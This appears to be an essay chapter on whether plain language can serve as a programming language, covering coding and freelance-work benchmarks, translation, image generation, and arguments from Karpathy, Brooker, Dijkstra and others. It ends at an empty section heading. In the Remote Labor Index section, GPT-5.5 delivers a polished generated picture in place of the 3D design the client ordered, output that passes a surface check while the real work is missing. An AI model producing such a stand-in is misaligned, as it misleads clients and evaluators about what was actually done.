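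SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding test for about a year and a half. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to stop too. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 could not solve consistently. In 59.4 percent of the problems, the tests or the description had a serious flaw.

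Some tests were too narrow. One bug report, for a tool called pylint, is a request for the tool's diagrams to show the types of a function's inputs. The original developers solved this by adding a function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the report, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. Other tests were too wide. A problem from the algebra package SymPy describes one bug, but the original developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

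The 59.4 percent applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited and would be far too high for the whole set. Still, it amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500. A model with no inside knowledge would have trouble getting much above 84 percent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 percent.

Models had information about the benchmark's problems that the descriptions did not contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentions that this parameter may have arrived around version 4.1, a detail from Django's release notes. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developers' fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the wording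 of a comment next to the changed lines. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Even with perfect tests, a change could pass and still be unwelcome. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review changes that the automatic grader had accepted. They would have kept many of these changes out of their projects' main code. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and covered 95 of its 500 problems. The official fixes average about 17 lines, so the models were failing to satisfy maintainers on fairly small jobs.

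### Grading what the request leaves out

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark based on maintainers' judgment. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than twenty open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the conditions under which they would merge a solution. Some conditions are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Every other solution receives a weighted total of the conditions it meets.

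The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications and that most benchmarks contain little else. Its example is a task from Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, in which the model must write a faster replacement for part of a Python package. The task is hard, but the model hardly has to guess what the user wants, because the prompt lists the features to leave out, requires the code to treat 1 and True as equal, as Python does, and specifies a speed 5,000 times that of the original.

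FrontierCode's prompts leave more for the model to infer. Suppose a user reports a bug in the code that exports a file, and the same bug exists in the code that prints it. A sensible colleague would fix both, much as Miller's readers went on to the next employee without being told to. Cognition's graders treat fixing both as part of the request. They also check whether the model reuses the project's existing code, follows its conventions, and writes tests that would catch a bug.

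The pylint problem also depended on something the report left out, the name get_annotation, which no reader could have inferred. An experienced developer could infer most of what FrontierCode requires by reading the project. Deciding what a developer could infer takes judgment, and Cognition leaves that decision to the people who maintain the code.

This harder standard separated models that had scored similarly. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, the eight models in Cognition's comparison scored between 43.9 and 54.6 percent. On version 2.0, they ranged from 17.7 percent for Kimi K3 to 45.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

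Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result so far. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) compares this with 42.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published later that month, lists Opus 5.5 at 47.3 percent, almost two points more than in October, so a difference of a point or two between models probably means little.

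The 49.1 percent score is an average of partial marks and zeros, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge half of Fable's changes. It does show that the best models still miss much of what an experienced developer would take for granted. These models had closed most of the gap on HumanEval-style exercises, where the description and a few examples contain nearly everything the model needs.

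### Translation

For decades, machine translation had its own software. The translation websites of the late 2010s ran on neural networks that developers had trained only to translate, using millions of sentences paired with their translations. Like a large language model, such a network calculates the probability of an output given an input, one token at a time. But its input contains only the text to translate and a code for the target language.

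A translation system often needs more information than the sentence it is translating. The English question "Can you send me your report?" has at least two German versions. "Kannst du mir deinen Bericht schicken?" suits a friend, and "Können Sie mir Ihren Bericht schicken?" suits a new client. A system that receives only the English sentence has to pick one. Some providers added a switch for formal address, and others let companies upload a glossary of their own terms, but developers had to build each of these features separately.

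With a general model, the user puts her instructions into x along with the text. She can ask for a German translation in a warm tone for a client she has never met, with the product names left in English and every line short enough to fit on a button. None of this requires a new feature. She can also paste in last year's letters to the client and ask the model to match them, or ask afterwards why it chose a certain word.

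Sometimes the user has to supply information that the original text doesn't contain. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on the limits of plain language, gives the example of a nurse. An English sentence can describe what a nurse did without revealing whether the nurse is a man or a woman, but many languages with grammatical gender force the translator to choose or to add that the gender is unknown. A dedicated translation system chooses without telling the user, while a general model can follow an instruction about gender or ask the user, though it may also just choose.

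Translations are harder to grade than programs because they can't be run against tests. For years, researchers relied on BLEU, a formula that counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. If the reference is "The meeting has been called off", the correct translation "The meeting was canceled" shares only two words with it, while "The meeting has been called" shares five but means nearly the opposite. Newer automatic measures, which use neural networks trained on human ratings, handle such cases better.

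The best-known comparison of translation systems takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT. The organizers choose recent texts, research teams submit their systems' translations, and the organizers add translations from general models and commercial services. For many language pairs, professional annotators then mark each faulty passage as a minor or major error and give the translation an overall score.

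In the 2024 round, general models reached the top group for most of the language pairs that people judged, though translation was not their main purpose. The organizers still did not consider translation solved, and for 2025 they picked harder texts because strong systems had become difficult to tell apart on easy ones. By then many specialist teams were also starting from a large language model and training it further on translations. The remaining difference was partly in how the systems are used. A specialist system still does one job, often at lower cost, while a general one accepts instructions about how to do it.

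Both remain weak in languages with little written material online. A model's training data may include billions of English sentences but only a few thousand in a small language. Its token vocabulary also usually suits the larger languages, so it splits words in the small one into many short pieces. Translation quality in small languages is also harder to measure, because professional annotators are harder to find and the automatic measures were trained mostly on ratings of larger languages. Users cannot check the translation themselves if they don't read the language, even when it looks fluent.

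### Images, sound and video

Typing "a cat asleep on a piano" into a computer used to bring up photographs other people had taken. To get a new picture, a person had to draw it or learn a program such as Photoshop. An image generator can now produce a new picture from that phrase.

Many of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image emerges. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption, so each step brings the image closer to one that the prompt could describe.

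The effect of the prompt can be too weak, and a common trick called guidance strengthens it. At every step the network makes two predictions, ε₀ without the prompt and ε₁ with it. The software then exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε₀ + w × (ε₁ − ε₀)

When w is 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. If the prediction for one point of the image is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and w is 5, the software uses 0.7. Larger values of w make pictures follow the words more closely, but also make them less varied and sometimes make their colors less natural.

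Video generators apply the same idea to many frames together, which helps keep the cat's appearance consistent from one frame to the next. For speech and music, the network can work on a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment) or on a compressed version of the recording.

Another approach turns pictures and sounds into tokens, like those a language model uses for text. One network converts an image into a sequence of numbers from a fixed list, and a second turns such sequences back into images. A language model can then learn to continue a text with image tokens as it does with words. General chatbots came to handle several media partly through this method and partly through tool calls. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate image model, DALL·E 3. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a model that generated the image itself. With the earlier picture in its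 context, such a model can act on "same cat, but make the piano white", which a program that starts afresh with each request could not do.

Researchers first measured whether a picture matches its prompt using networks that score how well an image and a caption go together. These scores depend more on whether the right objects are present than on how they relate. If the prompt is "a red cube on a blue ball", a picture of a blue cube on a red ball can score about as well as a correct one. Later tests check the details one at a time. For the prompt "three apples to the left of a mug with the word OPEN on it", an object detector counts the apples and compares their positions with the mug's. A picture with four apples fails, even if it looks good. Text-recognition software reads the word and counts the wrong letters.

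Tests of this kind work only for things that a detector can recognize, and they don't measure whether anyone would want the picture. To measure that, researchers show people two images made from the same prompt and ask which they prefer. But these votes reflect both how appealing a picture is and how well it matches the prompt. If the prompt asks for three apples, people may still prefer a beautiful picture of four to a dull one of three. For video, researchers must also check things such as whether objects move plausibly and whether actions happen in the order the prompt gave.

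The tests also cover only what the prompt says, and a user may have much more in mind. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly long prompts for pictures of dogs. The first asks for dogs on grass, the next specifies dalmatians, and the last describes characters from the 1996 film *101 Dalmatians* sitting on a bench and on the grass beside it. Each prompt narrows the range of possible pictures, but even the longest does not determine the actual frame from the film. They find the same in music, where "relaxing piano music" is an efficient request if many pieces would do, but someone who wants a particular melody is better off writing down the notes. People who want a specific picture often lengthen their prompts with each attempt or add a sketch showing where things should go.

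### Whole commissions

Paying clients usually want more than a single image or function. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 complete freelance projects, collected mostly from people who work through the freelance platform Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the client's files and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. They cover 23 of Upwork's categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis.

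Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as a replacement. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

The rise since then has been steep. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, about twice the next model's result.

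Better models account for only part of this. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that critiqued the work until it passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The scores therefore reflect each model together with its setup and budget, which is also how a client would use it.

The projects show what mistakes models still made in the middle of the year. One brief asked for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Another brief asked for a floor plan and images of a redesigned bathroom for an architect's client. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator,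 but its 3D model of the room was a misshapen block without any surfaces. The picture would have done well on a test of whether it matched a prompt, but the client had ordered images of a particular design, and GPT-5.5 had not produced that design.

An automatic judge is likely to miss such a fake, because it would have to open the 3D file in the right program and look around. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge gave the newer GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while the human evaluators gave it 6.25 percent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

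The time a project had taken a person was a poor predictor of whether a model could do it. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. It is therefore risky to assume that a result for one kind of request will hold for another, even though users type both into the same box.

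The index also leaves out some of the difficulty of working for real clients. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, and the professional who had done each job supplied its brief, so the brief contained enough information to finish the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

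For the index, the Center for AI Safety installed more than thirty professional programs on the agents' computers, including Blender for 3D models, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. Each has its own menus, file formats and conventions, and a freelancer may spend years learning one of them. Whichever program the work requires, the client provides a written brief and a folder of files, and the model now operates the program.

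## The case that plain language is now a programming language

A brief that is enough to produce a working program looks a lot like a program itself. Several prominent engineers and executives now call it one, but they mean different things. Some expect models to carry out English instructions directly, so that much of today's code disappears. Others expect models to write plenty of code from requests in plain language.

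### Karpathy's Software 3.0

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, gave the best-known version of this case in a talk to students, *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025). He sorts software into three kinds. Software 1.0 is code that people write. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which people shape by choosing the training data. Software 3.0 is the prompts that people give to a large language model.

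His example is sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. For a shop's customer reviews, the 1.0 version might be a few lines of Python:

```python
GOOD = {"great", "love", "fast"}
BAD = {"broken", "slow", "refund"}

def sentiment(review):
    words = review.lower().split()
    score = sum(w in GOOD for w in words) - sum(w in BAD for w in words)
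    return "positive" if score > 0 else "negative"
```

The function returns "positive" for the review "I would not call this great" because it counts "great" and ignores "not". Adding a period at the end changes the answer to "negative", but only because "great." is not on the list. A programmer can trace both results to a line of code and fix them, but customers will keep phrasing complaints in new ways, and each one may need another rule.

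For the 2.0 version, developers collect thousands of reviews, have people mark each one as positive or negative, and train a neural network on them. Nobody writes a rule about "not", because the network learns its effect from the marked reviews. If the network misreads sarcasm, the developers add sarcastic reviews and train it again. Karpathy compares networks like this one, which can only sort reviews, to fixed-function computers.

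The 3.0 version is a sentence asking a language model whether the review is positive or negative, perhaps with a few examples. If the shop owner wants the model to ignore complaints about the courier, she adds a sentence saying so. With a different prompt, the same model will translate the review or draft a reply to it. Karpathy calls the model a new kind of computer mainly because its behavior depends on the text in its context window, much as an ordinary computer's behavior depends on the program in its memory.

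Karpathy expects the new kind of software to replace parts of the older kinds, as he saw happen at Tesla. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, once relied on a large amount of C++ code, some of which combined images from different cameras. As the neural networks improved, they took over that job and the team deleted the code. Even so, he advised the students to become fluent in all three kinds of software, since each has its advantages.

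A year later, Karpathy (2026) gave bolder examples in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. One was the installer for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. An installation script for many kinds of computer usually grows long and complicated, because its author has to foresee the differences between them. OpenClaw's installer was a block of text to paste into an agent, which looks at the computer, installs the program and deals with errors as they come up. The script that renamed the holiday photos could overwrite one of them because its author had not included an instruction to stop. An agent following written instructions may notice the problem and stop without such an instruction, though it may also miss it.

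Karpathy's other example is MenuGen, an app he had built for restaurant menus without pictures. It read the names of the dishes from a photo of the menu and generated a picture of each one. Then he saw a version that needed no app. The user gives the photo to Google's Gemini and asks for pictures of the dishes, and the model returns the photo with the pictures added. Karpathy concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". He can imagine computers in which a neural network does most of the computing and uses an ordinary processor only for tasks that need exact results.

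In both examples English replaces code, but in most of Karpathy's own work it seems to have produced more code. In March 2026 he said that he had hardly typed a line of code since December because agents were writing it for him (Fortune, 2026). In June he said that his own demand for software was growing substantially (quoted in Willison, 2026), and he mentioned dashboards, single-use apps and test suites ten times as large, all of which are Software 1.0.

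Trencseni (2025) had raised this objection the previous summer in *Karpathy*. He argued that operating systems, browsers, games and most business software still ran on ordinary code, though people now produced that code differently. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang (2025) also thinks Karpathy puts too much weight on prompts. He argues that the successful products combine models with code, which is why engineers who build such combinations have done better than those who only write prompts. Karpathy's practical advice in 2025 was closer to this view than his slogan was. He told developers to build applications around the model, with buttons and visible markings for each change, because people find text slow to read and check.

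### Welsh's computer without programs

Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who in 2023 was selling a platform for language-model applications, went further than Karpathy. In the talk that included the stock-price prompt, he argued that computer science had always been about translating ideas into programs that people write, maintain and understand. He said that people are bad at all three and that fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped. On one slide, he dated the slide rule from 1859 to 1975 and computer science from 1959 to 2030.

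Welsh expected the change to come in two steps. In the first, a human manager decides what to build, a model writes the code, and a human reviews it. He calculated that GPT-3 could produce a programmer's daily output of about 100 lines for 12 cents, compared with $1,200 for a person. The prices on his slides give 2 cents. Either GPT-3 figure covers only writing the code, not paying the people who would still decide what to build and review the result.

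In the second step, people stop asking for programs and teach models to solve problems directly. Welsh called the result a "natural language computer". The program is text in ordinary language, and the model acts as the processor. External tools serve as peripherals, and a searchable store of documents serves as long-term memory. When a customer writes to a shop, for instance, the model might send a one-sentence request in English to each of three agents. The first looks up the customer's order history, the second checks the stock, and the third issues a return label.

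The design still contained some code. Below the English examples about Apple and Tesla, Welsh's slide shows the ordinary Python function that looks up a share price. It sends a request to a financial website, finds the decimal point in the reply and keeps two digits after it. The model chooses when to call this function, but the price comes from formal code.

Welsh's strongest argument appeared two years later, in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. He said that even a roomful of Turing Award winners could not write a program to summarize an article, yet people get summaries from language models every day. Plain language has no formal notation to compete with in a task like this, because no one has formally described what makes a good summary. Karpathy made a similar point in 2026 about models that organize messy documents into a wiki.

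Welsh doesn't really regard plain language as a programming language. In his view, an intelligent machine "does not need to be programmed". He gave the example of asking someone to pick up grapefruit at the store, where you state what you want and rely on the other person's judgment instead of listing the steps. He expects people to instruct computers the same way, and thinks that anyone who sees this as translating English into code is missing the point.

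The 2023 slides also acknowledge a serious difficulty: nobody understands how large models work. Researchers found by experiment that models solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, which no one had designed them to do. Karpathy likewise complains that models come without a manual. A COBOL programmer could look up what MULTIPLY does before using it, but someone who writes a prompt has to try it to see what it does. Even then, good results on ten articles are only indirect evidence of how the prompt will work on the eleventh.

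### Huang's language called "human"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at London Tech Week in June 2025 that there was a new programming language called "human" (Newsio, 2025). He reasoned that most people don't know C++ and very few know Python, but "everybody knows human" (The Hans India, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025).

The claim that plain language is now a programming language is about access. In *Nvidia's CEO Says It No Longer Matters If You Never Learned*, Shibu (2025) reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called AI the "great equalizer" because non-experts can now prompt it to write a program. This requires only that people can get a useful program by describing it, even if English remains imprecise and code remains in use. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia's chips run many of the models.

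Karpathy's experiments in 2025 partly support him. He built a simple iPhone app in a day without knowing Swift, the language it was written in. He also had a web app, MenuGen, running on his laptop within a few hours, but he needed another week to add logins, payments and a web address, and spent most of it clicking through settings in a browser. Karpathy was already an expert programmer, so his success is weak evidence of what someone who has never programmed could do.

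### Brooker's argument from conversation

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, starts from the way people have always ordered software. Brooker, in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, a blog post from December 2025, accepts the usual objection that natural language is ambiguous, including the version that Dijkstra made famous. He even supplies an example. Programmers who implement Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, often introduce the same bug because of ambiguous wording in a paper that explains it. But he denies that ambiguity makes programming in natural language impossible. His argument has four steps:

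1. Almost every program begins as a request in natural language, from a customer, a manager or someone else who needs it.
2. Such requests are usually vague and incomplete, and developers manage to build working programs from them anyway. They fill some of the gaps from context and common sense, and they ask about others.
3. Language models can now take part in these conversations.
4. Ambiguity is therefore no more fatal to programming in natural language than it was to hiring a programmer.

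Suppose a shop owner asks a developer for a daily report of the average order. The developer might ask whether "average" means the mean or the median, a question Brooker uses as an example. If the day's five orders were $10, $12, $14, $16 and $448, the mean is $100 and the median is $14. The owner may not have thought about the difference until the developer asked. Her answer becomes part of the specification, and neither of them would say that her first request had failed.

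Brooker sees repeated correction as the way programming in plain language works. He thinks critics overlook this when they imagine a machine that must turn one messy description into a perfect program, and count every correction as a failure. He sees this process in vibe coding, which means building software by prompting a model and judging the running result without reading the code, and in the more formal practice of having an agent work from a written specification. Linestarve's *Ambiguity in natural language interfaces for programming* makes the same argument using the example of requests for help with a company's in-house software. The programmers who answer these requests already serve as a natural-language interface, and they usually cope with the ambiguity.

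The first step is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it seems to. The owner who asked for an average was not programming. After talking with her, a developer chose one meaning and wrote it in a formal language, and in Brooker's account someone or something still has to do that. His argument supports the claim that a model can do much of a programmer's job. Whether that makes English a programming language depends largely on whether we would have called the owner's English one when she was talking to a developer.

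Brooker concedes that if a wrong answer looks right, nobody knows to continue the conversation. An average order of $100, for example, is believable even when it's wrong. He considers this tolerable for most programs, whose results "don't matter all that much", but not where security, the law or other software depends on an exact answer. In those cases, he would go back to a formal notation such as Rust, SQL or TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs. He doesn't see this as a defeat, since people would have avoided formal notation for most of the work.

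He is more interested in a second remedy, which some of his colleagues have tried on written policies. Their software translates a policy into formal logic, then shows the customer a restatement, the variables it uses and what each one means. It also checks for contradictions and generates test cases for the customer to judge. In the shop's case, the owner could see a restatement that defined the average as "the total divided by the number of orders" and object before she relied on the figure.

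Brooker predicts that programming will remain a conversation with "the occasional descent into mathematical precision". This forecast is safer than Welsh's because Brooker does not say how often "occasional" is, so it could still be right if people wrote a great deal of formal code.

### Syme's argument from generality

Brooker thinks conversation can resolve ambiguity, while Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next, the research group of the code-hosting company GitHub, thinks much of it is not a problem. *On Natural Language Programming* (Syme, 2025) claims that well-written natural language is now good enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly, though this still requires the writer to write well. Syme proposes that a "Clarity Supremacy" might replace the "Symbolic Supremacy", under which only formal notation counted as a proper way to instruct a machine.

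In a second post the following month, *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, Syme (2025) compares the practice to constraint programming. A constraint programmer states the conditions that a solution must meet, and a program called a solver searches for one. Suppose a conference has three talks, A, B and C, and the only requirement is that A comes before B. Of the six possible orders, three qualify: ABC, ACB and CAB. The organizer hasn't specified which of the three she wants because any of them would suit her.

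Now the speaker for talk A misses a train and cannot go first. The solver adds that condition and finds CAB. If the organizer had specified the order ABC at the start, her instructions would have been more precise, but they would now have no solution. Syme calls what she left open "useful generality" and argues that the skill often lies in specifying less. OpenClaw's installer is a good example, because its text doesn't dictate every step and so can work on a computer its authors never considered.

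The comparison is weaker in one respect. A constraint solver works with conditions that have a fixed meaning, so any solution it returns satisfies all of them. A language model may misread a condition or fail to meet it, and it also has to guess at conditions the user never stated. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a laptop probably doesn't mind which temporary files it deletes, but she cares very much about keeping her photos. Her request doesn't mention either. Syme's argument holds when whoever reads the request can tell which unstated details matter to the user, as Brooker's developer did by using common sense and asking questions.

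### Whether a model can replace the person who interpreted the request

The argument therefore depends mostly on Brooker's third step. A developer given a vague request filled some gaps from what she knew and asked about the rest, and a model has to do both reasonably well.

Models have much of the general knowledge that people use to fill gaps in instructions, but that knowledge has odd holes. Karpathy's favorite example in April 2026 was a person who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to drive or walk. A leading model might recommend walking because it's so close, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The same model could reorganize a 100,000-line program. Karpathy attributes the contrast to training, in which laboratories concentrate on skills that are valuable and easy to check, such as coding. It's harder to check whether a model has understood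 what a customer meant, so by the same reasoning that skill may improve more slowly.

A developer also knows things about her employer that no public text contains, such as which customers the sales team never counts. Karpathy noted in 2025 that a coworker picks up such knowledge over the years, but a model does not do so by itself. Someone has to put it in the prompt. Brooker answers that each finished specification becomes context for the next conversation. Once the owner has settled what "average" means, nobody has to ask again, though this only works for knowledge that someone thought to write down.

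The FrontierCode results suggest that models often fill such gaps, but not reliably. Evidence on how well they ask clarifying questions is harder to find. The failures on the Remote Labor Index are only weak evidence against Brooker's method, which relies on continued conversation, because none of the index's projects allowed for that. A fairer test would give developers and agents the same vague requests, let both ask questions, and have the customers judge the results.

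The most instructive case so far is a bug in MenuGen. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. Karpathy's agent tried to match each purchase to an account by comparing the two email addresses, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing. Each user needed a permanent ID instead. Clarifying an ambiguous word such as "average" would not have prevented this bug, because the agent had to consider whether the two addresses might differ. Testing the app with the same address for both services would not have revealed the problem, since every purchase would have reached the right account.

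Human developers make mistakes of this kind too, and Brooker's argument only requires models to do about as well as people. With a model, a misunderstanding that once wasted a week may waste only a few minutes, so a customer can tolerate more of them, provided that somebody notices them. A customer who hired a developer was also paying for someone to notice mistakes. Karpathy wants a person to keep doing this in professional work, which he calls "agentic engineering" to distinguish it from vibe coding. In vibe coding, the customer has to notice mistakes herself. She needs no training to see that a button is the wrong color or that a dish has no picture, but she will not see that another user's credits are missing unless she knows to look for them.

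## The case that formal notation cannot be replaced

The rule behind the MenuGen bug, to give the credits to the account with the buyer's email address, sounds sensible in English. Edsger Dijkstra thought that plain language makes such mistakes easy to make and hard to notice. His *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978) made the classic case for formal notation. Programmers often call the essay EWD667, after its manuscript number. In July 2026 Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend tried to prove a related claim mathematically, and their proof makes it easier to see what the case depends on.

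### Dijkstra's argument

Dijkstra was answering people who disliked the care that formal notation requires. They blamed computers for following instructions that contained obvious mistakes, and they hoped for machines they could instruct in their native languages. Such machines would be more complicated, but they would do part of the user's work.

He objected that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can give both the person and the machine more to do, rather than just shifting a fixed amount of work between them. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, breaks this extra work into four parts: stating what you want, interpreting the statement, checking that it was understood, and resolving ambiguities. A shop owner can type her question about inactive customers in a few seconds, but she then has to find out what the computer counted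 as an order.

Engineers had learned to prefer what Dijkstra calls narrow interfaces, which let only a few well-defined things pass. For instance, the tool find_inactive_customers accepts only a date, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

Dijkstra's main evidence comes from the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. Progress came with the notations of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. A famous problem by the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi shows the difference. A square and ten of its roots make 39, and the reader has to find the root. His solution is a recipe: halve the number of roots to get 5, multiply that by itself to get 25, add 39 to get 64, take the root, which is 8, and subtract 5. The answer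 is 3. In modern notation the same steps are:

x² + 10x = 39
x² + 10x + 25 = 64
(x + 5)² = 64
x = 3 or x = −13

Each line follows from the one before by a rule that a schoolchild can check. Working in symbols also gives a second solution that the recipe does not give. Dijkstra called formal notation a privilege because it lets children do what once took a genius.

His history is sweeping, and notation was only one reason mathematics advanced. Mathematicians also never gave up words. A modern proof mixes symbols with sentences, so the history is a better argument for adding notation to ordinary language than for replacing it.

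The part of Dijkstra's essay that matters most for today's models is his claim that the "naturalness" of our native languages comes down to how easily we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, most people would accept the rule "This 10 percent discount is only for customers who have no discount" without a second thought. But if a database enforces it as a permanent condition, no customer can ever receive the discount, because anyone who receives it has a discount. To make the rule work, a programmer has to give separate names to the discount a customer had before the offer and the one she has afterwards.

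Formal rules catch only some mistakes of this kind. The script that renamed the holiday photos was valid Python but could still destroy a photo. Dijkstra knew this and called the computer an automaton "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions". He claimed only that programming languages produced error messages for many silly mistakes that would have led to wrong answers in machine code.

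Barretto (2025), in *On Large Language Models*, thinks those error messages also improve the programmer's ideas, because compiler errors and failing tests force her to revise a flawed plan. Coding agents often fix the code without showing the user the errors. The program may then run correctly even though the user's plan is as confused as it was at the start.

### Hard to make and hard to use

Dijkstra ended with what he called a gut feeling that machines people program in their native languages would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". His predictions about making and using them have not held up equally well.

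Dijkstra was too pessimistic about building machines that people could program in their native language. Codex was writing short programs from English descriptions 43 years after he predicted that the attempt would fail. His guess of "a few thousand years", for which critics sometimes mock him, was about how long people would need to develop a usable formal system if they had only ever had their native language for communicating with computers. Nobody can test this guess, because engineers already had formal languages and used them to build language models. Some researchers have nevertheless started to move from prompts back toward formal notation. *FASTRIC* (2025), for example, proposes a specification language for prompts.

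Whether the machines are hard to use depends on the job. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) published whenwords, a software library that contains no code. It turns computer timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library consists of about 500 lines of description, 125 tests and a short prompt with instructions for an agent to write the code and run the tests until they all pass. Claude Code succeeded on the first attempt in every programming language Breunig tried.

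*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, describes a larger job that went worse. OpenAI had published a long written specification for Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents, and invited people to have an agent build it in any language. Gonzalez had Claude Code build it in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, Gonzalez gave the program a sample task, creating an empty code repository, and it ran without making any progress.

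Gonzalez also points out how little of the specification is ordinary English. It lists database fields and their types, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and includes whole procedures in pseudocode, an informal notation that looks like a program. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code or something very close to it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one attempt at one program. Besides the difference in size between the two cases, Breunig's agent had tests to run, whereas Gonzalez only prompted the agent to follow the document.

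Haldar accepts Dijkstra's argument for compilers and operating systems, where "correct" has an exact meaning. He thinks it applies much less to ordinary business software, whose owners find out what they want while someone is building it and have always written their requirements in English. Brooker makes a similar point about conversation. But even a casual app has parts with only one right outcome. MenuGen can show any appetizing picture of a dish, but it has to give credits to the person who paid for them.

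### Trust in tools that do what they are told

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, raised a different objection in early 2024. In *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, he recalls that he has been programming since he was eight and has always trusted the computer to do exactly what he told it. If a program failed, he had made a mistake, and once he fixed it he could rely on the result. He calls this a "social contract". With a language model, he may correct his own mistake and still not get what he asked for. He also quotes the entrepreneur Phil Libin, who says engineers use formal languages because they make it "much, much easier to specify what you want".

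Marcus's objection is strongest when a model carries out the prompt directly. Suppose a model using the shop owner's prompt to sort reviews misreads one complaint, and she adds a sentence to correct it. That sentence can change how the model reads other reviews, including some it had sorted correctly. Models can also become less accurate as a conversation continues. *FASTRIC* cites a 2024 test in which leading models followed instructions with 87.7 percent accuracy in the first turn and 70.7 percent in the third.

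A program written by a model runs as predictably as one written by a person, but generating it again may produce a different program. Breunig considers this a serious obstacle to selling software as a specification, because each customer would have a slightly different program and the supplier would struggle to reproduce a customer's bug.

Marcus has since warmed to coding agents. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applies that description to Claude Code, whose source code had leaked. He was pleased to find a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points in it, and he concludes that Anthropic did not trust a model alone where it needed exact results. The leak does show a great deal of ordinary code around the model. But users of Claude Code still type English, so the leak is evidence that such systems need formal code inside them, not that their users need to write it.

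### The ladder of specification

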